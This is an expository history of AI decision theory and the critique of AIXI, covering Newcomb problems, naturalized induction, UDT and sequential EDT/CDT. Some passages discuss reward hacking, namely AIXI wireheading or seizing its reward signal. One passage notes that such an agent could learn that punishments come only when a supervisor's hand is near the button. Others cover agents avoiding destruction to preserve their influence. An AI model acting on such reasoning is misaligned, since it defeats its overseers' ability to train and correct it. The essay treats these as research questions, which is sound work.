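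If the game is repeated, AIXI has more reason to experiment. Suppose it has always taken both boxes and received $1,000. It can't yet tell whether the opaque box is always empty or whether the game pays for leaving the other box behind. Taking only the opaque box costs AIXI $1,000 in the first case. In the second, AIXI gains $999,000 in this round and every later one. With 100 rounds left, AIXI should try it if the second possibility has a probability of more than about 0.00001.

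After AIXI finds the million, it still has to consider whether the box would have been full anyway. It can test this by taking both boxes again, and it will get only $1,000. After a few such switches, a program that fixes the contents in advance may need an extra bit per round to specify what was in the box, while the program that pays according to the action stays short. AIXI then takes one box in every round, including the last.

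AIXI learns to take one box because its hypotheses leave out the causes of its actions. It therefore has to treat any lasting correlation between its actions and its rewards as an effect of the actions. That inference is safe for a medical researcher who assigns treatments by coin toss, but AIXI's actions aren't random, and the predictor has studied them. AIXI gets the million because it is wrong about when the box is filled. A CDT agent who knows when it is filled, and knows that her earlier choices don't affect the forecasts, keeps taking both boxes. The same inference would harm a physical machine built along AIXI's lines if a hidden fault both made it choose some action and later reduced its reward. The machine would treat the action as the cause of the loss, much as an EDT agent treats smoking as the cause of harm in the smoking lesion problem.

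With transparent boxes, AIXI sees the contents before it acts. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing it. If AIXI sees a full box, every program still consistent with its observations has already printed "full", and no later action can change that output. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, so in a single game AIXI takes both, unless it gives weight to strange programs in which the money vanishes. The predictor foresees this, and AIXI finds an empty box. In repeated play, AIXI might leave the $1,000 if it expected this to keep the box full in later rounds, though it would still take both in the last one. But it can test this only after seeing a full box, which happens only if it was already going to leave the money.

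### Yudkowsky's challenge of 2003

Hutter listed how one AIXI would interact with another among the questions that still needed study. He also reported that simple approximations of AIXI had played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with results that supported the theory as far as such limited experiments could. Yudkowsky had raised a harder case in early 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He claimed that AIXItl would fail a certain fair and physically possible challenge in which success was measured purely by reward. The challenge was a form of prisoner's dilemma, and he argued that AIXItl would do badly because it cannot reason about its own reasoning.

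On the same list he described what he called the Golden Law, by which an agent chooses as if she controlled the output of every sufficiently similar decision process. In a message to another list on 20 May 2003, Yudkowsky applied this law to Newcomb's problem and wrote that solving it "requires a timeless formulation of decision theory". He credited Dai with a simpler version, in which the agent compares the state of the multiverse given each choice she could make.

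These messages weaken the case that timeless decision theory developed separately from criticism of AIXI. Yudkowsky's texts of 2009 and 2010 don't use AIXI in their argument, but he had stated the theory's central idea six years earlier, on a list where he was also arguing about AIXItl's faults. The messages don't show whether the idea or the criticism came first. He may have found the fault in AIXItl by applying an idea about copies that he already had, since Hofstadter had published his account of superrationality in 1985.

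### The anvil

By 2014 the best-known objection to AIXI was that it stands outside its world. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, set out the objection on LessWrong in a series of posts that included *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014). He drew heavily on Yudkowsky, who wrote in a comment there that Solomonoff induction "will not work as a conceptual foundation". They used the name naturalized induction for the problem of replacing it with a way to form beliefs about a world that contains the reasoner as a physical part.

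Critics' standard example is a robot controlled by AIXI, running on impossibly powerful hardware. The robot drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. A person would expect to see nothing afterwards, but AIXI still predicts further observations and rewards, because all its plans run to cycle m, the end of its planning horizon.

Bensinger had posted *The Problem with AIXI* by late March 2014. It is a dialogue between Rob B, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect after the anvil lands. Rob B finds it hard to say. If AIXI had spent its life in a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

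Xia suggests that a human supervisor could train AIXI by reducing its reward a little whenever it picked up an anvil or went near a cliff. Rob B replies that some dangers give no warning, and that a supervisor can punish AIXI only for those she recognizes. Rob B also argues that AIXI might suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, in which case small punishments would not stop it from jumping, and that it could notice that the punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button.

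Xia then proposes adding death to the hypotheses by letting programs print a special symbol that nothing may follow, or letting them halt. Rob B replies that a program needs extra bits for a rule that has never applied before. A program that fits AIXI's experience so far and then continues in the same way will be shorter, so AIXI will never strongly expect to die. Xia points out that AIXI could correctly predict that the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will continue with 2 and then endless zeros. Rob B accepts this, but doubts that AIXI's experiences before it reaches a cliff will look like a countdown.

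AIXI does have hypotheses on which it dies, since, as a commenter noted, some of its programs run forever without printing anything further. In Hutter's formula, such a program contributes nothing to any sum that runs to cycle m, so AIXI treats it as giving zero reward. AIXI would therefore try to avoid dying if its rewards were usually positive and try to die if they were usually negative. The objection has to be that AIXI gives these programs too little weight until it is too late.

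### Inputs and bridge hypotheses

Another complaint is that AIXI values only its inputs, which leaves it open to wireheading. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the AIXI researcher, Muehlhauser (2013) recalled a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Orseau showed that some advanced agents would wirehead, like rats that can stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Hutter thought a robot with AIXI for a brain probably wouldn't wirehead, because it would then soon die and collect little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to the same paper. His argument works only if AIXI expects death to reduce its reward, which the anvil example calls into question.

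A designer could instead have the agent value the state of its environment. Alex Mennen had already described a version of AIXI that does this. Bensinger granted in the comments on his February post that this was possible, but worried that such an agent would still misunderstand its own position. It might edit its camera to show paperclips and treat this as a way of creating real ones.

Bensinger traced these faults to AIXI's lack of bridge hypotheses, his term for beliefs that link an agent's inputs and outputs to physical events in its model of the world. His example is Cai, an imaginary AI with a body made partly of tiles. Cai should be able to consider whether a tile to its left is the same thing as the leftmost part of its visual field. AIXI can't consider such questions because, according to Bensinger, it has a "bridge axiom", a fixed rule that identifies its experience with whatever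 an environment program prints. It can revise its beliefs about which program is running, but not about how the program's output reaches it.

Rob B proposes looking for the simplest lawful universe in which data like the agent's would likely occur, together with a simple bridge to the agent. He admits that the proposal is informal and that nobody has shown it would work better than Solomonoff's method. The proposal also leaves open how to choose among bridges, which need their own standard of simplicity.

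This argument hardly involves predictors. It comes closest to Lewis's twins when Rob B remarks that if two physically identical AIXI agents met, neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's. He uses this to explain why AIXI would not learn about its own death by watching others die, and doesn't ask whether the twins would cooperate. The posts are about what an agent can learn and whether it will survive, and the harm they describe would occur even if nobody predicted anything.

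### The specialists' replies

Three AIXI researchers commented on Bensinger's drafts, and he posted their replies without naming them. The researcher who replied in the most detail rejected his main claims, arguing that having no more observations is not really different from receiving the same blank observation and the same low reward forever, which AIXI can represent. The researcher said AIXI can also represent damage, because an environment where one action has the effect of another from some cycle onwards is just a different environment. AIXI would choose to move its left arm and see the right one move. The same applies to any computable change to its sensors. The researcher answered the anvil objection by saying that any learner may do something fatal before it has evidence of the danger, and that a trainer can protect AIXI as adults protect children. The researcher accepted that AIXI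 might learn to seize its reward signal, and that controlling it for long periods might be very hard in practice.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader compared AIXI with people, noting that small children underestimate danger, many adults expect an afterlife, and some people take drugs that act directly on the brain's rewards. Bensinger answered that if adults understood death no better than AIXI does, they would routinely drop anvils on their heads. He added that people can predict roughly how an injury or a new drug will affect their minds. He blamed AIXI's failure to do this on its prior, which neither more data nor more computing power would correct.

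Hutter did not join the discussion, but a commenter who had talked to him gave a rough summary of his view. According to this summary, Hutter expected AIXI to form a model of its body by watching itself through its camera, as a person sees her hand when she writes. The model would cover all of AIXI's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions. On this view, the anvil problem would not matter in practice.

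The replies seem right about what AIXI can represent. AIXI needs only a program that prints the right results, whatever else that program gets wrong. This is also why it can learn to take one box. The replies also weaken the argument about extra bits, because a program that simulates the room and reads the signal from the robot's camera will predict a dead signal once the camera breaks, without any special rule for death. But they don't establish that AIXI would give such programs enough weight before its first serious accident, and neither side proved anything about the weights. A person can learn about her own death from other people's because she takes herself to be like them. One reader suggested putting several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors, letting each read the others' inputs, and then crushing one. The survivors might find that the shortest program treats all the machines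 alike, including themselves.

Some readers thought the distinction between Cartesian and naturalistic agents mattered less than Bensinger supposed. One argued under his February post that he had combined two problems. The harder one was how to learn by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. Reinforcement learning researchers knew this problem well, and the early AIXI papers had avoided it by assuming that an agent can always recover. The reader doubted that it could be solved in general without supervision or prior knowledge of the particular environment. The other problem, how to plan when actions may change the agent, seemed easier to the reader, at least for computable agents. Dai responded instead that UDT already solved the problem.

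### An agent computed by its world

Orseau and Ring, who used AIXI-like models, had already concluded that separating the agent from its environment was a mistake. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they compared the usual framework to dualism and warned that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or hardware. They removed the separation in two steps.

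In the first step, the agent's code and memory are stored in the environment. At each moment the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program will actually be, so it can alter or destroy the agent. A separate machine with unlimited power still runs the code. In the second step, the environment runs the code as well, and the agent gets only as much computation as its world provides. If πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the world at time t, the value of a history is

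V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × (γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)), summed over the possible πₜ.

Here ρ gives the probability that the world will produce each next state, u is a utility function and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The formula has no actions, observations or input channels, and it maximizes only over π₁.

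Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent begins as a square of cells, some of which form a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to find ways to avoid them. The program doesn't need to contain a description of its goal. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur soon after the start, and the heart may drift away from the original cells.

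They also noticed that if the environment can contain the agent's code, then for every reward-seeking agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore eventually do as well as all others in every environment. Yudkowsky's restriction to decision-determined problems would exclude such an environment, because its rewards depend on the agent's code rather than on what the agent chooses.

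Orseau and Ring don't discuss predictors, but their formula implies one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If a predictor reads the initial program π₁ before filling the box, the best program takes one box, even when the box is transparent. But comparing initial programs changes only the agent's own part of the world. If an exact twin already exists elsewhere, choosing a different π₁ doesn't change the twin, so the best program defects against it in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Dai had conjectured both results for an AI whose creator follows CDT. The intervention is now on the choice of the initial program instead of on each action. Orseau and Ring come close to saying this when they write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They then add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

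Orseau and Ring's paper won an award for the best idea at the conference where they presented it. Two years later, MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares (2014) took up its term in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, presented at the same conference series. Orseau and Ring had set self-reference aside by picking the initial program with the highest value, whether or not it reasons about itself.

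## The first exchanges between the two lines of work, 2011–2014

In 2014, Dai told Bensinger that UDT already solved the problem Bensinger was describing. Other supporters of UDT had been saying much the same in comment threads for about three years, usually in reply to questions about AIXI. Even in 2014, a commenter who spelled out the argument said they hadn't seen anyone write it up.

### An agent that finds itself in the world

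In 2011, Daniel Dewey was trying to design AI goal systems that would not wirehead, and readers of one of his papers discussed AIXI's lack of any representation of itself. One of them complained that the timeless and updateless decision theories had a similar problem. An agent that reasons about its own decision needs some way to refer to itself, and hardly anyone had discussed where it would get one. Computer scientists had worked on self-representation for decades, but as the commenter understood this work, programmers had to build each self-representation by hand and connect it to whatever it represented.

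Supporters of UDT replied that the agent needs only its own source code. Suppose the world is a program W with no input, and the agent is a program A that has the source code of both. Like Slepnev's agent, A searches for statements of the form "if A() = a then W() = w". It can find them by identifying a part of W that performs the same computation as A and working out how that part's result affects the result of W. Nobody has to tell A which part of the world it is. If W contains several copies of A, or a predictor that simulates A, the same search accounts for all of them.

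This also gives A a reason to avoid dropping an anvil on its own hardware. It can work out that destroying the parts of W that match its own code would end its influence over later events, and that building a faster copy of itself would extend that influence. It might still take its hardware apart for materials if that served its goals, but it would do so knowing that it would lose this influence.

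The supporters admitted that they could not yet build such an agent. Nobody had a precise version of the theory that did everything they wanted. They knew of algorithms that could reach a stated level of utility when the problem allowed it, but none that could maximize utility. The method also has the same weakness as Slepnev's agent, since "if A() = a then W() = w" can have a spurious proof.

A skeptic in the thread doubted that UDT would prevent wireheading. Supporters held that an agent could value the number of paperclips that really exist, whatever its senses report. The skeptic answered that everything an agent knows comes through its senses, and asked for a mathematical demonstration that the agent's concern for real paperclips would survive detailed knowledge of how the agent works. The request was reasonable, but nobody in the thread could provide such a demonstration.

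### A world with no place for the action

Another early argument against AIXI concerned its environment programs, which take actions as input. A machine built along AIXI's lines that studied its own hardware for a long time might come to favour a program that simulates the whole room, including the machine. Such a program predicts the machine's movements from the physics of its circuits and ignores the actions that the formula supplies. It therefore outputs the same observations and rewards whichever action the machine considers, so all actions are equally good under this program.

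If programs of this kind had all the weight, the machine would have no reason to prefer one action over another. Even if they had only 99.9% of it, every choice would depend on the programs with the remaining 0.1%, however badly those described the world. A better understanding of physics could therefore make the machine's decisions depend on its least plausible hypotheses.

Whether this would happen depends on the lengths of the programs. A program that simulates the machine has to specify the machine's code or a physical history that produces it. A program that reads the supplied actions avoids this, but it needs extra instructions for inserting them into an otherwise lawful world. Nobody has shown that the first kind would usually be shorter, and AIXI's exact choices are uncomputable, so no program can simulate them. The argument is still useful because it clearly separates the two approaches.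 The program that leaves AIXI indifferent describes a complete physical world with no input for an action, which is the kind of world UDT was meant to handle. A UDT agent's choice matters there because the world already contains the computation that produces the choice.

### Yudkowsky's charge against UDT in 2013

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that UDT had a Cartesian boundary too. In a 2013 discussion of why LessWrong readers favour one-boxing more than professional philosophers do, he wrote that UDT as then formulated divided the universe into an environment and "a UDT algorithm in a Cartesian bubble". He said that TDT was supposed to do better, though he granted that nobody had supplied the general procedure it needs for working out logical consequences.

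The comment surprised people who worked on UDT. Dai answered that he had designed the theory to get away from AIXI's dualism. This agrees with his 2012 list of motives, but he made both statements years after designing the theory. A participant added that UDT's universe can be a computation that takes no arguments, unlike AIXI's environment programs.

Yudkowsky worried partly that such a universe, a big computation containing separate, exact copies of the agent's algorithm S, seemed different from a graph in which some nodes only correlate with the agent. Dai replied that his 2009 post also covered subroutines that only partly match S. He conceded that he had not written explicitly about looser correlations, but he expected UDT to handle them as well as TDT would if both were given the same missing procedure.

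A third participant gave an example from the Game of Life in which the grid starts in a simple configuration and runs for so long that evolution produces a structure logically equivalent to the agent's source code. UDT applies to that structure even though nobody placed it there or marked it as the agent, so the participant concluded that there is "nothing Cartesian about UDT".

The example answers the part of the charge that concerns the agent's world, because in the theory ordinary physics can produce the agent and destroy it. But it doesn't address the definition of S, which is still a function from input strings to output strings. Yudkowsky returned to this the following year.

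### Dai and Yudkowsky on naturalized induction, 2014

Bensinger followed his February 2014 post with one that traced AIXI's faults to Solomonoff induction. In the comments, Dai asked whether he was spending a lot of time on a problem that somebody had already solved.

Dai's argument starts from the fact that mathematical truths have physical consequences. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, so a computer searching for such numbers will never find any. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact, because it is the output of some algorithm. It therefore has consequences for any physical system that runs the algorithm.

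People may be unsure whether a given computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem, and an agent may likewise be unsure whether some physical system runs its decision algorithm. Dai thought these were two cases of one problem, which any generally intelligent system has to solve before it can use mathematics to predict physical events. Once it can do that, it can consider what would happen in the universes it cares about if its algorithm returned X on input Y. Dai concluded that such a system needs no bridge hypotheses specific to agents and their experiences.

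Yudkowsky was excited by this because it might answer part of the question of how to write bridging laws. But he considered it progress on only one aspect of one aspect of naturalized induction, and he listed what it left out.

He first asked how an agent would recognize processes that run the same computation as itself. Another copy might receive the same information in a different code, say with black and white pixels swapped. When the agent chooses a map from inputs to actions, it should use its mathematical intuition to infer that the other copy follows the corresponding map in its own code. Yudkowsky accepted this in principle, but nobody had built the mathematical intuition. Dai seems right that the agent needs no special kind of hypothesis here, since a calculator's display also uses a code, and anyone predicting what it will show has to work out that code. But his argument assumes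 that the agent can draw the right conclusions about outputs it will not return. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can fail to do so even when it has read all the relevant code.

They agreed that UDT does not determine which universes the agent should consider or how much weight each should get. But UDT weakens Bensinger's argument about extra bits, because it assigns weight to whole worlds, and a world in which an anvil can crush a computer needs no special rule about that computer's input.

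Yudkowsky also asked how an agent could use a model that is smaller than the world. No agent can simulate every atom around it, so it has to reason about anvils and cameras while allowing that they are made of smaller things. Dai thought it plausible that a principled theory of logical uncertainty would provide the method. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting probability theory to provide the one true prior. He predicted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would leave most of the details open and require too much computation, and that researchers would need further inventions comparable to causal models. Later work has so far supported his prediction. Logical induction, for example, does not specify which objects an agent should put in its model.

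The next item was self-modification. UDT offers an answer to whether an agent can foresee that an anvil will destroy it, but Yudkowsky was more concerned with how an agent can trust a successor that it builds or becomes. Researchers called agents that can pass on their goals and methods to successors tiling agents, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to designing them. Yudkowsky doubted that work on UDT would produce tiling agents, and thought work on tiling agents was more likely to help with UDT. In comments under Bensinger's February post, he wrote that the issues raised by a naturalistic design are central to stable self-modification, because they concern how the system models its own workings and tries to change them. He had given the needs of a self-modifying AI as a motive for TDT in 2009, so for him this concern already connected decision theory to the criticism of AIXI.

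They also disagreed about what counts as solving a problem. Dai held that reducing one problem to another that researchers must solve anyway counts, but Yudkowsky did not use the word "solve" that way. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or helps researchers understand the originals. Dai's reduction meets the second condition because it shows that an agent who asks "which physical object is me?" and a player who asks what her twin will do both need to know which processes depend on a computation. No one in either line of work had described the problems that way before. But Dai had not solved the resulting problem, and several items on Yudkowsky's list were not part of it.

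Bensinger said that he and several others did not understand UDT well enough to judge it. He wanted concrete cases where UDT agents do better than AIXI, because these would show that AIXI's problem had a formal solution. Dai replied that he had attended two MIRI workshops on decision theory and that, as far as he knew, nobody there had found UDT hard to understand or expected it to have trouble with this kind of problem.

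### Whether UDT has a boundary of its own

Yudkowsky's last item was how an agent should update when nothing specifies in advance what counts as its senses. Dai didn't see why this was a problem for UDT. A preprocessor would encode the sensory data digitally, UDT would compute the best map from inputs to outputs, and the machine would apply that map to its current input and send the result to its actuators. Dai asked whether this setup counted as having a predetermined Cartesian boundary, and why anyone would need to do without one.

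Yudkowsky asked him how an agent should extend its old map, which covers only the old inputs, if somebody adds a new sensor. Yudkowsky found it more natural to imagine an AI with bridge hypotheses that could treat any event in its memory as an observation and condition on it. UDT might do the same by letting an agent build a successor with different inputs, but this would bring back the unsolved problems of tiling agents.

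Dai can answer part of this. A policy in UDT 1.1 already covers every possible input string. If the strings can be of any length and contain everything in the agent's memory, they include the ones it would receive after somebody installed the sensor. The agent could choose its response to those strings in advance if it could work out which worlds would produce them. The difficulty remains if the designer has made the input format too narrow.

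But UDT chooses only between maps from inputs to outputs, which limits the agent's options. Two programs may return the same output for every input while one takes a second and the other takes an hour and overheats the computer. UDT can't prefer the faster program because both implement the same map, even though the difference affects the world. The designer must also decide which physical events count as the agent's input and output before the theory applies.

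Yudkowsky was right that UDT contains a fixed interface, but it is a weaker boundary than AIXI's because it is part of how UDT defines a choice, not part of its model of the world. UDT's world-programs include the process that runs S, the sensors that supply its input and anything that might damage them.

### Kosoy's updateless intelligence metric

Vanessa Kosoy, who posted as Squark, was already working on a formal theory that combined the two lines. In a comment on Bensinger's February post, she wrote that her earlier model solved AIXI's "duality and ontology problems", and that she had since realized how to use UDT in it. She called the result the updateless intelligence metric.

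An intelligence metric is a formula that gives any agent a score. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed one in 2007 that rates an agent by its expected reward across computable environments. AIXI scores highest on it. Kosoy kept the idea of scoring agents but changed what the formula scores and how.

She begins with an abstract robot made up of a universal computer and some input channels. The metric rates programs that could run on this robot. Like AIXI, the metric uses Solomonoff's prior, but she applies the prior to strings of bits that represent the universe rather than to the agent's sensory data. To reason about what follows from a mathematical supposition, she uses a prior over logical statements from the notes of a MIRI workshop. The preferred program is the one that scores highest among programs of a given length.

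Because Kosoy compares programs rather than maps, her metric can take limited computing resources into account. She also said that input channels and arbitrary events in the robot's memory have similar status in her formalism, which is relevant to Yudkowsky's question about new sensors. Orseau and Ring had also compared programs in 2012, but in their formula, changing the agent's initial program leaves an existing twin unchanged. A version of UDT should let the twin's behaviour change too if it depends on the same computation.

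Kosoy's metric defines what the best program of a given length would have to maximize, but she couldn't write that program down and did not claim to have a design for an agent. Löb's theorem was still an obstacle for the logical prior, though she thought she could overcome it. She also planned a version for agents that are unsure about things like a very distant digit of pi. The metric still requires someone to specify the robot's basic design, so part of the old boundary remains in the description of the hardware. Even so, it formally addressed two items on Yudkowsky's list, the choice of prior and the cost of computation, within a single theory that was also meant to use logical dependence.

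### MIRI's research agenda

MIRI's research agenda treated the two subjects separately. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list four topics for research on highly reliable agents: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself). They criticize AIXI under realistic world-models and discuss the twin prisoner's dilemma under decision theory.

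On world-models, Soares and Fallenstein ask what would replace Solomonoff induction when the agent is part of its environment. Solomonoff's theory specifies a set of possible environments, a simplicity prior over them, and a rule that scores the agent by how well it predicts its next observation. An embedded agent should consider only environments that contain it, and they ask how to define that set. UDT suggests a partial answer, though they don't mention it in their discussion of world-models. A UDT agent can consider every world-program, because worlds where nothing depends on its output don't affect its choice. This is enough for choosing an action, but it doesn't provide a way to score the agent's predictions.

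They also want to score agents by the history of the environment instead of by observations, to avoid wireheading. This raises the question of how to find the things people value in a model of the world. Their example is rating a system by how much diamond it produces, where the designers define diamond by its atomic structure. A program that simulates quantum physics may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to an atom. In the comments on his February post, Bensinger had similarly noted that designers at the start of the twentieth century might have let an AI think only in terms of configurations of atoms. UDT also has this problem, which is a version of the translation problem that Dai had listed in 2009.

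Soares and Fallenstein present logical counterfactuals as an open problem in decision theory. They use the twin prisoner's dilemma to ask what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or match the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

The agenda connects these two topics through the third, logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box that contains a complicated machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out, but a person may know the machine and still be unable to work out what it will do. They argue that an agent embedded in its environment is always in this position, because it cannot completely simulate a world that includes the simulation.

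Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a theory of logical uncertainty seems necessary both for naturalized induction and for a satisfactory account of counterfactuals. This is weaker than Dai's hope that such a theory might also settle how to reason with simplified models and about oneself. The agenda is closer to Yudkowsky's view, because it treats naturalized induction and counterfactuals as separate problems that share a prerequisite. Soares and Fallenstein do not compare the fixed channels of AIXI with the interventions of CDT under either heading. They come nearest to joining the two subjects in a footnote about game theory, where they write that the procedure they want must identify the best action even when there is no clear line between agent and environment.

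## Actions as impossible interventions, 2015–2019

AIXI doesn't need to account for what its own action reveals about the world, because Hutter's formula supplies the action from outside the environment program. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead puts the agent inside its own model of the environment. The researchers therefore had to choose between EDT and CDT, which philosophers had been comparing since Newcomb's problem. Their work began at a workshop that MIRI sponsored, so by then the two lines of research had people as well as problems in common.

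### An action that is also evidence

In the usual model of a learning agent, the designer supplies a function that takes an action and returns probabilities for what the agent will perceive next. Nobody can supply this function so easily when the agent is part of the environment. Everitt and colleagues give the environment a hidden state s, which may include facts about the agent that she cannot inspect, such as somebody's forecast of her choice. The hidden state influences both her action a and her next perception e. Her model of the environment therefore assigns probabilities to her own actions, and she can predict e in two ways:

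- EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a), summed over s
- CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s), summed over s

The formulas differ only in the last term, because an EDT agent treats her action as evidence about the hidden state and a CDT agent does not.

Philosophers had mostly applied EDT and CDT to single decisions. An agent who acts many times must decide how much of her own behaviour to treat as evidence. She can condition only on the action she is about to take, or on her whole plan, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. EDT therefore has two sequential versions, which Everitt and colleagues call action-evidential and policy-evidential. CDT has only one, because an intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state and later actions cannot cause earlier perceptions. Intervening on the whole plan therefore yields the same prediction as intervening on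 the next action.

One of their examples concerns a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. A doctor can remove the parasite for a fee that lowers her utility by 4, while an untreated infection lowers it by 10. If she skips the doctor, she may meet a kitten, and petting it raises her utility by 1. Infected people who meet a kitten pet it 80% of the time, and healthy people 20% of the time. Neither kind of EDT agent would pet it, because petting it would be evidence that she is infected. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so she pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent already counts her plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that she is healthy, so she values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and does not go.

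The two definitions do differ, but the agents' disagreement in this example depends on a quirk of the model. Every history contains two actions, so an infected agent who meets no kitten still makes a second, meaningless choice, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. If she had no second choice in that case, the policy-evidential agent would value skipping the doctor at about −5.1, and both agents would pay.

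A second example shows the cost of CDT. Before playing Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If the predictor has not yet made the forecast, a CDT agent signs, because she expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. An EDT agent would take one box anyway, so she expects $990,000 without a contract.

Everitt and colleagues judged the theories by how much utility their followers get. CDT does worse in the variants of Newcomb's problem and EDT does worse in the parasite cases, so they accepted neither as the final answer. They also found that a CDT agent's choices depend on how its uncertainty is modelled. A modeller can replace the hidden state with pure chance while keeping the probability of every action and perception the same. This makes no difference to an EDT agent, but a CDT agent then chooses exactly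 as an action-evidential agent would. The modeller therefore has to decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden causes of the agent's action and which is only chance, and they knew of no general principle for doing so.

They had also not put the agent completely inside her world. Her model must give every action some probability, even though she follows a deterministic policy. If she plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of her own source code, her choice and the copy's are logically connected, but a causal graph leaves that connection out. Everitt and colleagues noted that TDT and UDT were supposed to include such connections, but both had so far "eluded explicit formalization".

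### Two kinds of blackmail

A shorter version of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* was accepted for a conference on artificial general intelligence in the same year. In it, Soares and Fallenstein look for a procedure that identifies the best action available to an agent, given a description of the agent and the environment that contains it. No machine could run the procedure, but it would define what practical methods should approximate. The procedure has to specify what would happen if a deterministic part of the world did something it does not actually do. They argue that EDT and CDT both handle this badly.

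Their case against EDT is designed to get around the tickle defence. A program that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is honest and predicts the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming. She then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true:

- there is no scandal, and the program will pay;
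- there is a scandal, and the program will refuse.

The message explains this rule. Once the program has received it, paying implies that there is no scandal and refusing implies that there is one. An EDT program therefore pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

Paying has no effect on the scandal. A program that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so it loses about $100 million on average. A program that would refuse loses $600,000 on average and gets the message only when the scandal is coming anyway. Knowing its own desires doesn't help the EDT program, because the correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages, not from a hidden cause of the program's choice.

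Soares and Fallenstein argue against CDT that an agent who starts with the theory cannot completely repair it by rewriting herself. As Yudkowsky had noted, CDT recommends that she rewrite herself before a prediction is made but not after. Her preferences are the same at both times, but what her decision can causally affect has changed.

A blackmailer who already has an agent's original source code can exploit her if she regards the blackmailer's model of that code as a separate program that her decision cannot affect. Suppose she can adopt a rule of never paying before the blackmailer decides whether to release a virus. If she expects the modeled program to reject the rule, she expects blackmail whatever she does, and would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. She might even pay $49 million to avoid adopting the rule that would have protected her. Soares and Fallenstein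 take this as a reason not to rely on an advanced AI system to correct its own decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein recommend two changes, both of which they find in UDT. The first is to choose a policy before taking observations into account. A CDT agent who does this will refuse ordinary blackmail, since her policy affects whether anyone tries it. But she will still give in to the blackmailer who has her old source code, because her choice of policy has no causal effect on that blackmailer's model of her. She therefore also needs the second change, logical counterfactuals, in which she supposes that her algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

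The second change makes the graph harder to draw. CDT already has to pick out the agent's action in a detailed model of the world. A logical version also has to separate algorithms from the machines that run them and show how each affects the others. Soares and Fallenstein can draw the graph for an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, but they have no general method for an opponent that uses an imperfect model of the agent's algorithm and never refers to the algorithm itself.

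### Finding yourself before you choose

Under both EDT and CDT, an agent must work out which possible worlds fit her observations. If she describes those worlds physically, she has to decide which of them contain something that could be her. *Naturalized induction*, a 2017 post, presented this as a challenge to EDT, CDT and most other decision theories, though its author otherwise defended EDT against many common criticisms. The post said the challenge did not apply to logical decision theories, in which the agent chooses the output of an algorithm.

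Much can depend on the answer, as a simple case shows. A program sees a green light and must decide whether to pull a lever. It considers two worlds, which were equally likely before it saw the light. In the first, a computer runs the program's exact code and shows it a green light. In the second, a machine with quite different code responds to green lights as the program does. Pulling the lever gains $10 in the first world and loses $100 in the second.

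If the program might be the second machine, seeing the light rules out neither world, and pulling the lever is worth −$45 on average. If the program could not be that machine, seeing the light rules out the second world, because nothing there shares the program's experience. Pulling the lever is then worth $10. EDT and CDT lead to the same choice under either assumption, because they disagree about how to treat an action, and the uncertainty here is about what the observation shows.

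A UDT agent does not have to decide which machine she is. She keeps both worlds at their original weights and asks whether the second machine's output depends on hers. If it does, she leaves the lever alone. If it doesn't, she pulls it, because her choice makes no difference in the second world. Dai had claimed this advantage for UDT in 2014, and a commenter on *Naturalized induction* likewise said that the original UDT already took this approach. But the agent still needs to know whether two machines with different code depend on the same computation, which may be no easier than knowing whether she could be either of them.

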